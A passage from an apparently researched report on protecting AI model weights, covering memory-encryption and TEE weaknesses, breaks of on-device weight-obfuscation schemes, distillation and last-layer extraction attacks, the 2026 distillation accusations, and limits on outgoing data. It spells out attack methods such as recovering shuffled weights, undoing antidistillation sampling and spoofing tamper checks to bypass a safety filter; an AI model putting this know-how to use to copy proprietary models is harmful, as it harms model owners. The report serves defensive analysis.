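Existing servers can't gain this protection through an update. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption engine of current processors with new microcode. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

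Intel's stronger TDX mode is a partial measure that customers can use now. Intel (2026) explains that the processor stores a 28-bit tag with each line of memory, computed from the encrypted data, the address and a mark showing that the line belongs to a TEE. A randomly altered line would pass the check about once in 268 million attempts. The tags fit in space that memory modules reserve for error correction, so they use no extra bandwidth, but the server can correct fewer memory errors.

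DDRop still works in this mode because an old line passes the check with its old tag. The tags also leave the encryption deterministic, which is the weakness behind WireTap and TEE.fail. Intel recommends the mode only as additional protection against attacks that give memory duplicate addresses, such as Battering RAM.

Owners can protect some secrets in software. The random padding that AMD recommends against ciphertext side channels also defeats a passive interposer. But an owner can add this padding only to code in its own image, and the key that TEE.fail exposed was in Intel's program.

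### Lists of approved chips and known data centres

An owner can limit the damage from an attestation key stolen from another chip by accepting only particular chips. Each major TEE includes a unique chip identifier in its attestation report. In TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs a set of machines reads these identifiers and signs a certificate for each one. A verifier checks the attestation report, then compares its chip identifier with the one in the organisation's certificate. Reports forged with a key stolen from another chip fail this comparison, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from.

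Sakurai measured about five extra milliseconds per check on TDX and SGX. The organisation can also withdraw a machine's certificate without waiting for the chipmaker.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Needs a TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | Cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP | No |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX, TDX | No |
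| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, Arm's CCA | No |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | Cloud provider | TDX in the prototype | Yes |

A TPM is a separate security component, often a chip on the motherboard, that records what the machine has started and signs the record. Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance, which uses a TPM to show that a CVM runs on a machine in a known cloud. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the protocol checks that the TPM's record and the CVM's report come from the same machine. Without that check, an operator could combine a good TPM record from a data centre with a report from a CVM at home. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud. It doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which lacks registers for recording software that loads after launch.

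Adding a TPM has drawbacks. Sakurai cites a signing time of 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM's record and points out that TPMs have had security flaws. The delay hardly matters when a CVM attests once at launch, but it would add up for a service that attests every new connection.

All of these schemes rely on someone to guard the machine. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a neutral third party, because the provider would lose more in reputation and revenue from an attack than it could gain. This is plausible for a large cloud company as a whole, but less so for a bribed employee or a provider under government orders to cooperate. Sakurai leaves physical access to the organisation's own machines out of scope.

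These schemes can therefore help an owner who wants its model to run only in a trusted cloud, but they don't help much when the model is on the customer's premises, because the customer would then be vouching for its own building.

### Guards and sealed cases

An owner can also add its own physical protection around the customer's server, such as a locked cage with cameras, seals that show whether someone has opened the case, or an enclosure that erases keys when it detects tampering. Seals mainly deter attackers, because the weights may be gone by the time an inspector finds a broken seal. An enclosure that erases keys acts sooner, but only if it detects the attack, and it complicates routine work such as replacing a faulty memory module.

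Installing an interposer normally requires switching the server off, since memory modules in most servers can't be changed while the machine is running. The restarted CVM then has to request its key again, so an owner who runs the key-release service can investigate unannounced restarts. A customer can get around this by installing the interposer before the first launch, or by claiming the restart was for maintenance.

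AMD has begun to build tamper detection into some chips. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a second layer of silicon that covers the back of the chip, detects physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if someone removes the layer. The first samples are due in the second half of 2027. AMD says that tamper-resistant doesn't mean tamper-proof. The chips are specialised processors for defence, networking and similar uses, not the server processors that run CVMs. The layer protects only the silicon, while an interposer sits on the wires outside it.

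RAND lists AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX and SGX among commercial tools for protecting data in use, and says they protect it even when an attacker has taken over the operating system or other software. Using confidential computing for this purpose is a sensible part of a plan to protect weights, provided the owner keeps up with firmware fixes. But owners should not rely on the "tamper-proof" description that RAND repeats, because researchers have broken all three technologies with interposers. Physical security therefore needs its own budget and staff.

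An owner who can't trust the customer's building could place the server with an independent data centre under a contract that keeps both parties away from the hardware. Each would then rely on guards the other doesn't employ. But the customer's data would leave its premises, and many customers run the model locally to avoid that.

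## Protecting only part of a model on devices the user owns

The user of a phone or laptop can open the case and take over the operating system, and neither physical security nor contracts can prevent this. A company that builds a proprietary model into an app therefore gives every user a privileged attacker's access to the model, and the company loses control of it if even one user publishes the weights.

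Copying an unprotected model from a device the user owns takes little skill. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) loaded three small models on an NVIDIA Jetson, a computer for robots and similar machines, and recovered every byte of their weights using administrator rights, without exploiting a software flaw. The Jetson's CPU and AI accelerator share memory, as they do in phones, so a program on the CPU could read the weights the accelerator was using.

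Devices that users own mostly lack the hardware that protects models on servers. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, point out that confidential GPUs are largely limited to NVIDIA's recent server products. Phones do have TEEs, usually Arm's TrustZone, but Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, put TrustZone's protected memory at 16 to 64 MB. A single weight matrix from one layer of Llama 3 8B takes up 224 MB in the number format their calculation needs. Multiplying by it on a CPU took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token for the whole model.

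### Early designs that hid a few layers

Designers therefore keep a small part of the model inside the TEE and run the rest on the ordinary processor or GPU. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, lists attempts since 2019 to protect models with TEEs. Some early designs put a few layers in the TEE and left the others in plaintext.

Protecting only part of a model fails when the secret model started as a public one. Developers often fine-tune an open model, which changes its weights only slightly. An attacker can copy the exposed layers, replace the hidden ones with the same layers from the public model, and train the result briefly on answers collected from the device. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) is an early paper that used a public model to infer what the trusted execution environment was hiding.

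Hiding individual weights proved no better. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes a design called NNSplitter, which replaced only 0.002% of a model's weights with random values and kept the true ones secret. In 2024, other researchers noticed that a trained model's weights form a smooth curve when sorted, and that the replaced weights stand out from it. An attacker can therefore find the replaced weights and retrain only those.

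### A small example of masking

Later designs expose the whole model but scramble all of it. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a secret weight matrix W, with a semicolon between the rows:

x = (1, 2), W = [2 1; 3 4], xW = (8, 9)

Before shipping the model, its owner multiplies the first column of W by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps the columns. The device stores the result in ordinary memory:

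W′ = [5 4; 20 6]

The TEE keeps only the two factors and the column order. To run the layer, the device takes three steps:

1. The TEE adds a random mask, m = (4, 1), to the input and sends (5, 3) to the GPU.
2. The GPU computes (5, 3)W′ = (85, 38).
3. The TEE subtracts the mask's effect, mW′ = (40, 22), which leaves (45, 16). It swaps the two numbers, divides by 2 and 5, and gets (8, 9).

The attacker sees W′, (5, 3) and (85, 38), but not the true weights, input or result. Without the mask, the attacker could work out W from the true inputs and outputs, as they could from traffic on unencrypted links between GPUs. Real systems often do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, where a fresh random mask hides the input completely.

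Computing the mask's effect, (40, 22), took four multiplications, as many as the GPU did, so a TEE that repeats this for every new mask gains nothing by using the GPU. Designers therefore compute the effects of a few masks in advance.

Reusing a mask leaks information about the hidden inputs. If the next input is (3, 2) and the mask is the same, the GPU receives (7, 3). Subtracting the earlier message gives (2, 0), the difference between the two hidden inputs. An attacker who can set the layer's input to zero can learn the mask itself, because that is what the GPU then receives.

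### The attack on precomputed noise

Practical systems instead store a small set of masks and combine them with new random factors each time, so that no two messages carry the same mask. Saini and colleagues showed in February 2026 that this doesn't help. If a system stores two masks of three numbers each, every combination lies in one plane. An attacker who collects a few combinations can find the plane and filter out everything in it. The layer they attacked in Llama 3 8B takes 14,336 numbers as input, so ten stored masks leave 14,326 independent directions unmasked.

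The attack's main target was a design modelled on TransLinkGuard, which protects a language model by shuffling its weights and keeping the order secret. The attacker first has the TEE mask all-zero inputs, which returns pure noise, and uses the results to build a filter for that noise. The attacker then sends inputs containing a single 1, filters out the noise and sees where the 1 has landed, which reveals the shuffle one position at a time. The attack always failed when the attacker had fewer noise samples than there were stored masks, and always succeeded once the numbers were equal.

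| Model | Queries per layer | Minutes per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 |

At that rate, the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B would take just over three hours. The rebuilt model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It also produced 240 tokens per second, about 13 times the protected version's 18, because it no longer needed the TEE.

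Saini and colleagues attacked their own simulation of TransLinkGuard, not a product. Their version used precomputed masks, a shortcut that they argue such designs need to run large models at a usable speed. The attacker must also be able to feed chosen inputs to the TEE. A TEE could reject suspicious inputs, such as repeated zeros, but this would make the attack harder without fixing the flaw.

The same flaw defeats a common check against tampering. Soter and TSQP, two other designs, mix test inputs with known answers into the real inputs to catch a GPU that returns false results. Soter builds its tests from ten stored examples. An attacker who watches enough traffic can recognise any input built from those ten, answer the tests correctly and alter the other results. On a user's own device, this could let the attacker bypass a safety filter.

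Storing more masks only makes the attack proportionally longer. Using a new mask every time would fix the problem, but it made the system 37 to 55 times slower than using precomputed masks. After a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds instead of 3.6. A server run by the model's owner could instead supply single-use masks with their effects already computed. For Llama 3 8B, the effects alone would come to about 0.5 MB per token, so a 500-token answer would need a download of roughly 260 MB. The model would also stop working offline, and offline use is often the reason for putting it on the device.

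### Matching scrambled weights to a public model

The scrambling in the small example has another weakness, even if every mask is new. Multiplying a column by a factor doesn't change the ratio between its entries. The exposed columns (5, 20) and (4, 6) have ratios of 4 and 1.5. If the public model that the owner started from has the columns (2, 3.1) and (1, 3.9), their ratios are 1.55 and 3.9. The attacker can see at once that the owner swapped the columns, and has only the two factors left to find.

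In real models, columns have thousands of entries, and the attacker compares the columns' directions. According to Liu and colleagues, the 2025 paper *Game of Arrows* used this method to break five designs. It proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which changes each column's direction by adding a different multiple of one secret vector. The paper argued that undoing this would be as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem on which much modern cryptography relies.

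In August 2026, about a year after ArrowCloak appeared, Liu and colleagues reported an attack that breaks it. Because all the columns contain the same secret vector, there is a pattern across the matrix that a standard technique, singular value decomposition, can find and remove. They reported matching 99.92% to 100% of the hidden columns in six tests, and their rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs. The attack needed only the public model and the exposed weights, with no queries to the protected model. Adding more secret vectors helped somewhat. With 512 of them, agreement fell to 48%, but the attack still recovered 99.98% of the column order, and each extra vector adds to the TEE's computation.

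A month later, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the problem extends beyond one design. Several leading schemes scramble weights with combinations of four operations: reordering columns, rescaling them, changing a few scattered entries, and adding a simple matrix built from a few vectors. None of these hides the columns' directions well enough. Their attack extracted accurate copies from models protected by ArrowCloak, TSQP and a third design, LoRO, using the public model and typically less than 1% of the original amount of training data. Many systems change their scrambling every few rounds as a precaution, but in this attack that helps the attacker, who can compare several scrambled versions of the same weights.

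These matching attacks need a public model related to the secret one, so they pose little threat to a company that trained its model from scratch. The attack on precomputed noise would still work against that company. The many companies that fine-tune an open model for their app are the most exposed to both kinds of attack.

### Four recent designs

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scrambles every layer so that the TEE handles only the model's input and output. Zheng and colleagues split the filters of image-recognition networks into pieces and mix in decoys. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) removes the strongest components of each weight matrix and ships them separately, inside adapters that need a key. Naskar's Tessera is a design for a chip that decrypts weights on their way into the accelerator's own memory, so that shared memory never holds plaintext.

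| Design | Kept from the user | Security claim | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amulet (December 2025) | Masks, in the TEE | Exposed data reveal nothing about the weights | 2.8–4.8 times the latency of an unprotected GPU |
| MirageNet (January 2026) | Channel order, mixing factors and stored noise, in the TEE | Tested attacks do worse than learning from answers alone | 29% less throughput than a TEE–GPU baseline |
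| Tessera (April 2026) | Key and plaintext weights, on the chip | Shared memory holds only ciphertext | 1.6% of memory bandwidth, projected |
| LoREnc (May 2026) | Restoration keys, in the TEE | Resists two known recovery methods | Under 1%, on one block of one model |

The overheads in the last column are not comparable. Amulet's was measured on a laptop with Intel SGX and a gaming GPU, using models up to GPT-2 XL. In those tests, Amulet was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything inside the TEE. The scrambled models take more storage, and ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, grew from 90 MB to 266 MB. MirageNet's baseline already included a TEE, so its slowdown against an unprotected GPU is probably larger. Its abstract also gives a 16% saving over earlier schemes, but the figure still has a note beside it to fill in the real value.

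MirageNet's security result is weaker than it looks. Zheng and colleagues divided the accuracy of a stolen copy by the accuracy of one trained only on the model's answers, and got 0.56. An attacker can always get a ratio of 1 by ignoring the scrambled weights and learning from the answers, so a lower ratio shows only that the tested attack was a poor choice. It doesn't show that the design protects a model better than keeping its weights entirely secret would. The design also precomputes the effect of its mask, and if the device keeps using that mask, as the published set-up procedure suggests, it has the flaw that Saini and colleagues exploited. MirageNet works only on convolutional networks, so it can't yet protect a language model.

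Ahn and colleagues tested LoREnc mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. Without the keys, its score for matching pictures to prompts fell from 0.267 to 0.118. Fine-tuning on 100,000 images raised the score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. On a phone, LoREnc increased the running time only from 0.462 to 0.463 seconds, but this appears to cover just the extra arithmetic. It does not appear to include a trip into the TEE at every layer, which the scheme needs if the keys are to stay there. A user who obtained the keys could add the pieces together to recover the working fine-tuned model. LoREnc is therefore better suited to stopping unlicensed copying than to protecting a model from licensed users.

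Nobody has built Tessera. Naskar measured encryption and memory speeds on existing machines and calculated that a chip could reach 98.4% of full memory bandwidth, because it would prepare the decryption while waiting for the data. Tessera also has no protection against tampering. In the form of encryption it uses, flipping one bit of ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. Someone who can write to the memory could therefore make the kind of single-bit change that ruined image-recognition models in the Rowhammer experiments. Naskar ranks the lack of tamper protection as the most important gap to close.

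### Which designs have a proof

Most of this work supports its security claims by showing that known attacks fail, which is weak evidence that new attacks will fail too. Even a mathematical argument may not amount to a proof. To base their scheme's security on the hardness of Learning with Errors, ArrowCloak's designers had to show that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve that problem. Liu and colleagues say the designers did the reverse and rewrote their own formula to look like a Learning with Errors problem. For LoREnc, Ahn and colleagues prove that removing the strongest components of a weight matrix changes it more than removing the same number of any others, but this doesn't show that an attacker can't restore them. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger scrambling method, but they tested it only against their own unmodified attack and don't claim it is secure in general.

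If the TEE uses each mask only once, a classic proof shows that the masked input reveals nothing about the true input. The proof covers the data passing through a layer but not the scrambled weights, and it requires the fresh masks that made the system at least 37 times slower.

Amulet has the most ambitious proof, and it concerns the weights themselves. It hides both the input X and the weights W behind random matrices P, Q and S:

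X′ = PXQ, W′ = Q⁻¹WS, X′W′ = P(XW)S

Q and its inverse cancel when the GPU multiplies, and the result comes out already masked for the next layer. According to theorems stated by Mao and colleagues, an attacker who sees all the exposed data learns nothing about a layer's weights or true inputs, however many queries they make. The theorems assume a perfect TEE and masks drawn uniformly from all invertible matrices. They don't cover attacks that use a model's answers to copy it.

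The theorems can't hold exactly for the system as described. Amulet draws the entries of its masks from a fixed range between −1 and 1. If all of a layer's weights were a thousand times larger, the entries of W′ would be too, so W′ reveals something about the size of the weights. The activation functions leak more. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the signs have to be visible on the GPU. The factors that hide the numbers at this step are all positive and leave the signs unchanged, so an attacker who can read the GPU's data can count how many of the layer's true values are negative. For GELU, a smoother function that language models such as GPT-2 use, the true values appear in the exposed matrix, shuffled among decoys. None of this reveals the weights directly, but the guarantee is weaker than "zero information", and other researchers could use these leaks as starting points for attacks.

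Tessera's proofs show that two different 64-byte lines of memory never share an encryption counter. Its encryption, like AES-GCM, needs this to stay secure. But AES produces only 16 bytes at a time, so each line needs four counters, and the published formula supplies one. Numbering 16-byte blocks instead of lines would fix this but lower the largest possible model from 256 GiB to 64 GiB.

Nearly all of these papers also assume that nobody can break the TEE, although researchers have broken server TEEs with both software and hardware attacks. An attacker who owns the device can work on it for months without anyone noticing, and can buy another if the first breaks. For now, a company should put a model on users' devices only if it could accept the weights being published, and should run more valuable models on servers.

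## Extraction through answers and through the approved software

The claim's sixth premise is that nothing that legitimately leaves the protected boundary reveals the model. Even if the hardware worked perfectly, so that nobody could read its memory or forge its reports, an attacker could still learn about the model from its answers or exploit a flaw in the approved software, which has to read every weight to run the model.

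### Training a copy on answers

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. For prompts q₁, q₂ and so on, with answers r₁, r₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to minimise

L = −Σ log p(rᵢ | qᵢ)

where p is the probability that the student gives the teacher's answer to that prompt. The student never receives the teacher's weights and can have a different size and architecture. AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation becomes extraction when someone does it to another company's model without permission and ends up with a close copy.

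A copy can solve the same problems as the original without answering in the same way. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term fidelity for how closely a copy matches its target. It also notes that researchers can't yet calculate from existing theory how much an attacker could extract under given constraints, so the evidence comes from experiments.

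### Exact recovery of a model's last layer

Some models give up their exact parameters. A model that adds up ten weighted inputs and a constant has 11 unknowns, so 11 well-chosen queries with exact results are enough to solve for all of them. A language model is far too complex for this, except in its last step. There it multiplies a list of internal numbers, h, by a weight matrix W with one row for each token in its vocabulary:

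z = Wh

The result z is a list of scores, which the model turns into probabilities for the next token. Suppose h has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each list then has 100,000 scores, but every list is a combination of the same 4,096 columns of W. An attacker who collects a little over 4,096 complete lists will find that the later ones are combinations of the earlier ones. This reveals the size of h and also reveals W, except for an unknown 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that mixes its columns.

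*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reports that Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the weights of production language models in 2024 through carefully designed queries. The principle doesn't extend to earlier layers, because nonlinear functions separate them from the output. In the example, W has about 410 million weights, or 0.6% of a model with 70 billion.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities because of this risk. An owner who delivers a model in an encrypted environment can do the same by approving only server software that returns text without the probabilities.

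### How close the copies come

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six ways of training a copy of a model from its text answers alone. Each attack had 1,000 queries to Llama 3.3 70B and trained a copy that started as Llama 3.1 8B. They measured accuracy on six standard tests and the similarity of the two models' answers, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no closer than unrelated text.

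| Attack | What the attacker does | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Trains directly on the answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| SODA | Trains the student to prefer the victim's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | Keeps only the extracted solutions | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Generates follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Compares the victim's answers with the student's over several rounds | 57.41% | 0.289 |
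| GAD | Also trains a judge to tell the two apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |

The simplest method did about as well as any other. Its queries would cost about $15, assuming 1,000-token answers at $15 per million tokens. But none of the copies came close to answering as the victim model did. SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same whether it had 100 queries or 10,000, which suggests that most of the student's ability came from its original training. The student's answers were much less similar to the victim's at 10,000 queries than with smaller budgets.

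A few thousand general questions therefore don't produce a near-copy of a large model, but they can transfer a particular skill to a student model that is already strong. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, expanded them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters concludes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, but can preserve selected skills in smaller models that cost less to run.

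### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which makes especially useful training data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

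At 1,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, 16 million exchanges would cost $240,000. Coding sessions can be much longer, but even ten times that amount would be small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it can cost to train a leading model.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, along with the three companies Anthropic had already accused, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy and said that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

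China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and a pretext for an industrial monopoly (The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*). It also described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, objected that the agencies had published no evidence. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that independent researchers had raised the same objection to earlier claims about Kimi K3.

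Anthropic's description is the most specific, because the company can see its own traffic and says it traced some accounts to individual researchers. But it published counts and conclusions instead of logs, so outsiders can't check its claims. The agencies' description has at least one error in its dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025.

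People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. In April, White House official Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

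The accused companies allegedly paid for answers and trained on them, which memory encryption, attestation and a read-only image would not have prevented. None of the accusers describes an attack on a TEE or a theft of weights.

### Making answers less useful to a copier

Providers can limit how many answers each customer gets, reveal less in each answer, alter the answers, mark them, or look for suspicious customers.

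Rate limits make a large extraction campaign harder, but an attacker can spread requests over many accounts. Restricting what the model reveals often works better because the restriction applies to every account. OpenAI and Anthropic show users summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text, according to Libon and colleagues. Anthropic also stopped letting users write the beginning of Claude's answer, starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

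Some defences change the text itself. Antidistillation sampling makes the teacher favour tokens that should harm a student trained on them. In its original evaluation, the student's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about 40% while the teacher's fell by 20%, which is already a large loss for honest customers. Libon and colleagues showed that an attacker can undo much of the damage by deleting repetitive passages from the collected answers before training, without extra queries or knowledge of the defence. Liu and colleagues found that the defence hindered the attack with follow-up questions but had little effect on SeqKD.

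A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's answers, meant to carry over to any student model trained on them and so reveal the student's origin. Liu and colleagues tested three watermarking schemes, and the detectors often found no pattern in the student or gave misleading scores. Rewriting the answers weakened one scheme's signal but also made the student less accurate. Paraphrasing reduced its accuracy from 58.1% to 56.1%, and translating the answers into French and back reduced it to 48.6%. Even a watermark that survives only helps the owner identify a copy that already exists.

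The US agencies recommend watching for accounts that run nonstop or reach their maximum usage immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic says it has built classifiers for suspicious prompts and tools that detect coordination between accounts. It also shares indicators with other companies and has tightened verification for the types of account that fraudsters used most. These methods work best against large or unusual campaigns. In the benchmark, two of the three detectors recognised the generated follow-up questions, but SeqKD's ordinary-looking questions mostly passed as normal use.

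### When the customer owns the server

Most of these defences assume that the model's owner runs the service. If the model runs in an encrypted environment on a customer's premises, the owner may have no accounts to close, and can't look for suspicious prompts if the environment hides them. The customer pays only for electricity for each extra query. A server that generates 2,000 tokens per second could produce 16 billion tokens, the amount assumed for the alleged campaigns against Claude, in about three months.

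The agencies also suggest secretly altering answers for suspected copiers, or sending their requests to a weaker model. This conflicts with attestation, which lets customers check which software is answering them. The approved software could include such a feature, but a customer who audits the code would find it.

The approved software could instead count queries and stop at an agreed total. The count would need protection from the customer, who could otherwise restore an old copy of the machine and start again. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a broader version of this idea. Das argues that attestation is not enough to decide which outputs may leave. Attestation shows that the environment was in an approved state when a session began, but not that a particular user may export a particular piece of information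 at a given moment.

In his design, the model's output stays inside the boundary while a protected component checks the recipient, the type of information and the amount already released, then deducts the output from a fixed allowance. A checkpoint at the exit lets the output through only after both steps succeed. If the allowance is 100 releases and all have been used, restoring a snapshot taken after the twentieth must not make the other 80 available again. Every exit, including debugging tools, telemetry and direct transfers between devices, needs the same check.

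Das's unfinished draft describes an architecture but no protocol or working system. It mainly concerns information richer than ordinary text, such as token probabilities and the model's internal values. Das explicitly doesn't try to stop people from training on answers they are allowed to receive. His design would help against exact recovery of the last layer but do little against ordinary distillation.

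### Flaws in the approved software

An attacker who takes over the inference server can steal the weights directly instead of learning from the model's answers. For example, if the code that reads uploaded images has a bug, a user could send a malformed file that makes the server run the user's own instructions. Those instructions run inside the CVM with the server's rights, so they can read the weights and send them out. The attacker needs only a remote user's access, and attestation doesn't prevent the attack because approved code passes even if it has bugs.

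Pattern Labs and Anthropic list other ways to attack the CVM. It contacts outside services to fetch its key, look up addresses and download files, and a hostile host controls the connection. The host can pose as one of those services and send replies that exploit a bug in the CVM's software. If the CVM doesn't check certificates properly, the host can intercept its exchange with the key service. A flaw in the kernel, or in a library such as PyTorch, can also let an attacker in.

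They recommend starting from an empty image, adding only the libraries that the server needs and auditing each one. For the most sensitive models, they repeat RAND's advice to employ specialists who continuously search for unknown flaws. They also warn about the tools that build the image. In 2016, researchers showed that developers downloaded some enclave-building tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced the tools.

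Approved software can leak data even without a bug. NVIDIA's threat model does not cover logging of prompts and answers by the application, so they lose its protection if the server writes them to an ordinary log. Anyone who obtained the log could use it directly as training data to distil the model. A memory dump after a crash is worse, since it could contain the weights or their key.

The emergency image described earlier raises a similar problem, because an engineer who logs in to it can copy whatever it holds. The owner can reduce the risk by withholding the real model's key from that image and having engineers look for the fault with a substitute model, but some faults will appear only with the real model.

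### People who control the key

The key-release administrator is part of the trusted computing base and can defeat every protection with one policy change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways an attacker could gain the administrator's access, including a deceived employee, a hacked workstation, a leaked access token and a recruited insider. A careless administrator can do the same damage by writing a rule that accepts requests from outside the TEE.

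Where the owner keeps the key determines who can misuse it. A cloud provider's key service is convenient, but it is vulnerable to the hijacked-account attack described earlier, and the provider may be able to bypass its access policy. A service on the owner's machine avoids those risks, but the owner has to build it securely and check attestation correctly. The key can also be generated and kept inside the TEE that runs the model. It then never leaves the TEE, but some types of TEE have no secure permanent storage for it.

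Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption. For risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load the weights, so that an unexpected request fails. An owner can also require two people to approve each policy change. By default, NVIDIA separates running the key-release service from administering the host.

If an insider sells the key, someone who copied the encrypted weights years earlier can decrypt them. Replacing the key protects later versions of the model but not the old copy. Owners should therefore avoid using one key for many copies and treat the theft of encrypted weights as a serious incident.

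### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data can slow a thief who already has access to the plaintext weights. At 100 kB per second, copying 70 GB takes about 8 days, and copying 1 TB takes about 116 days. Users would hardly notice the limit if the model produces only text, because at about four bytes per token, 100 kB per second is 25,000 tokens per second, enough for 1,250 people who each receive 20 tokens per second. Images, video and large files need a much higher limit.

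| Thief's method | 70 GB model | 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy at 100 kB per second | 8.1 days | 116 days |
| Weights compressed to half their size | 4.1 days | 58 days |
| 100 accounts, with a separate limit for each | 1.9 hours | 28 hours |

Weights look almost random, so ordinary file compression saves little. A thief can instead halve the extraction time by rounding each one-byte weight to four bits, and the resulting copy usually works nearly as well. Using many accounts saves much more time if the output limit applies to each account separately. The owner therefore has to limit the total output across all accounts and all machines that hold the same model, since a thief who broke into ten machines could take a tenth of the weights from each.

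The delay helps only if someone uses it to detect and stop the theft. Eight days of continuous traffic at the limit should stand out on a server that is normally quiet at night. An attacker could send less and hide the weights inside ordinary-looking answers, but this would take longer.

The limit also has to be outside the thief's control, because a thief who has taken over the inference server can switch off a limit in the same program. When the model's owner runs the service, separate network equipment can enforce the limit. On a customer's premises, the customer runs the network and may be the thief, so the limit has to be in a separate attested component, such as a small gateway in its own CVM. The server must also have no other way to send data out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a list of permitted destinations could be too broad or fall out of date.

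No practical rate limit stops the theft of the 32-byte decryption key, which would take less than a millisecond to send at 100 kB per second. To prevent this, the approved software has to erase the key from memory as soon as it has loaded the weights, and request it again after a restart. A limit of 100 kB per second is also far too high to prevent distillation of a narrow skill. The 5,000 answers in the Shanghai project, at 1,000 tokens each, would total about 20 MB and take a little over three minutes to send.
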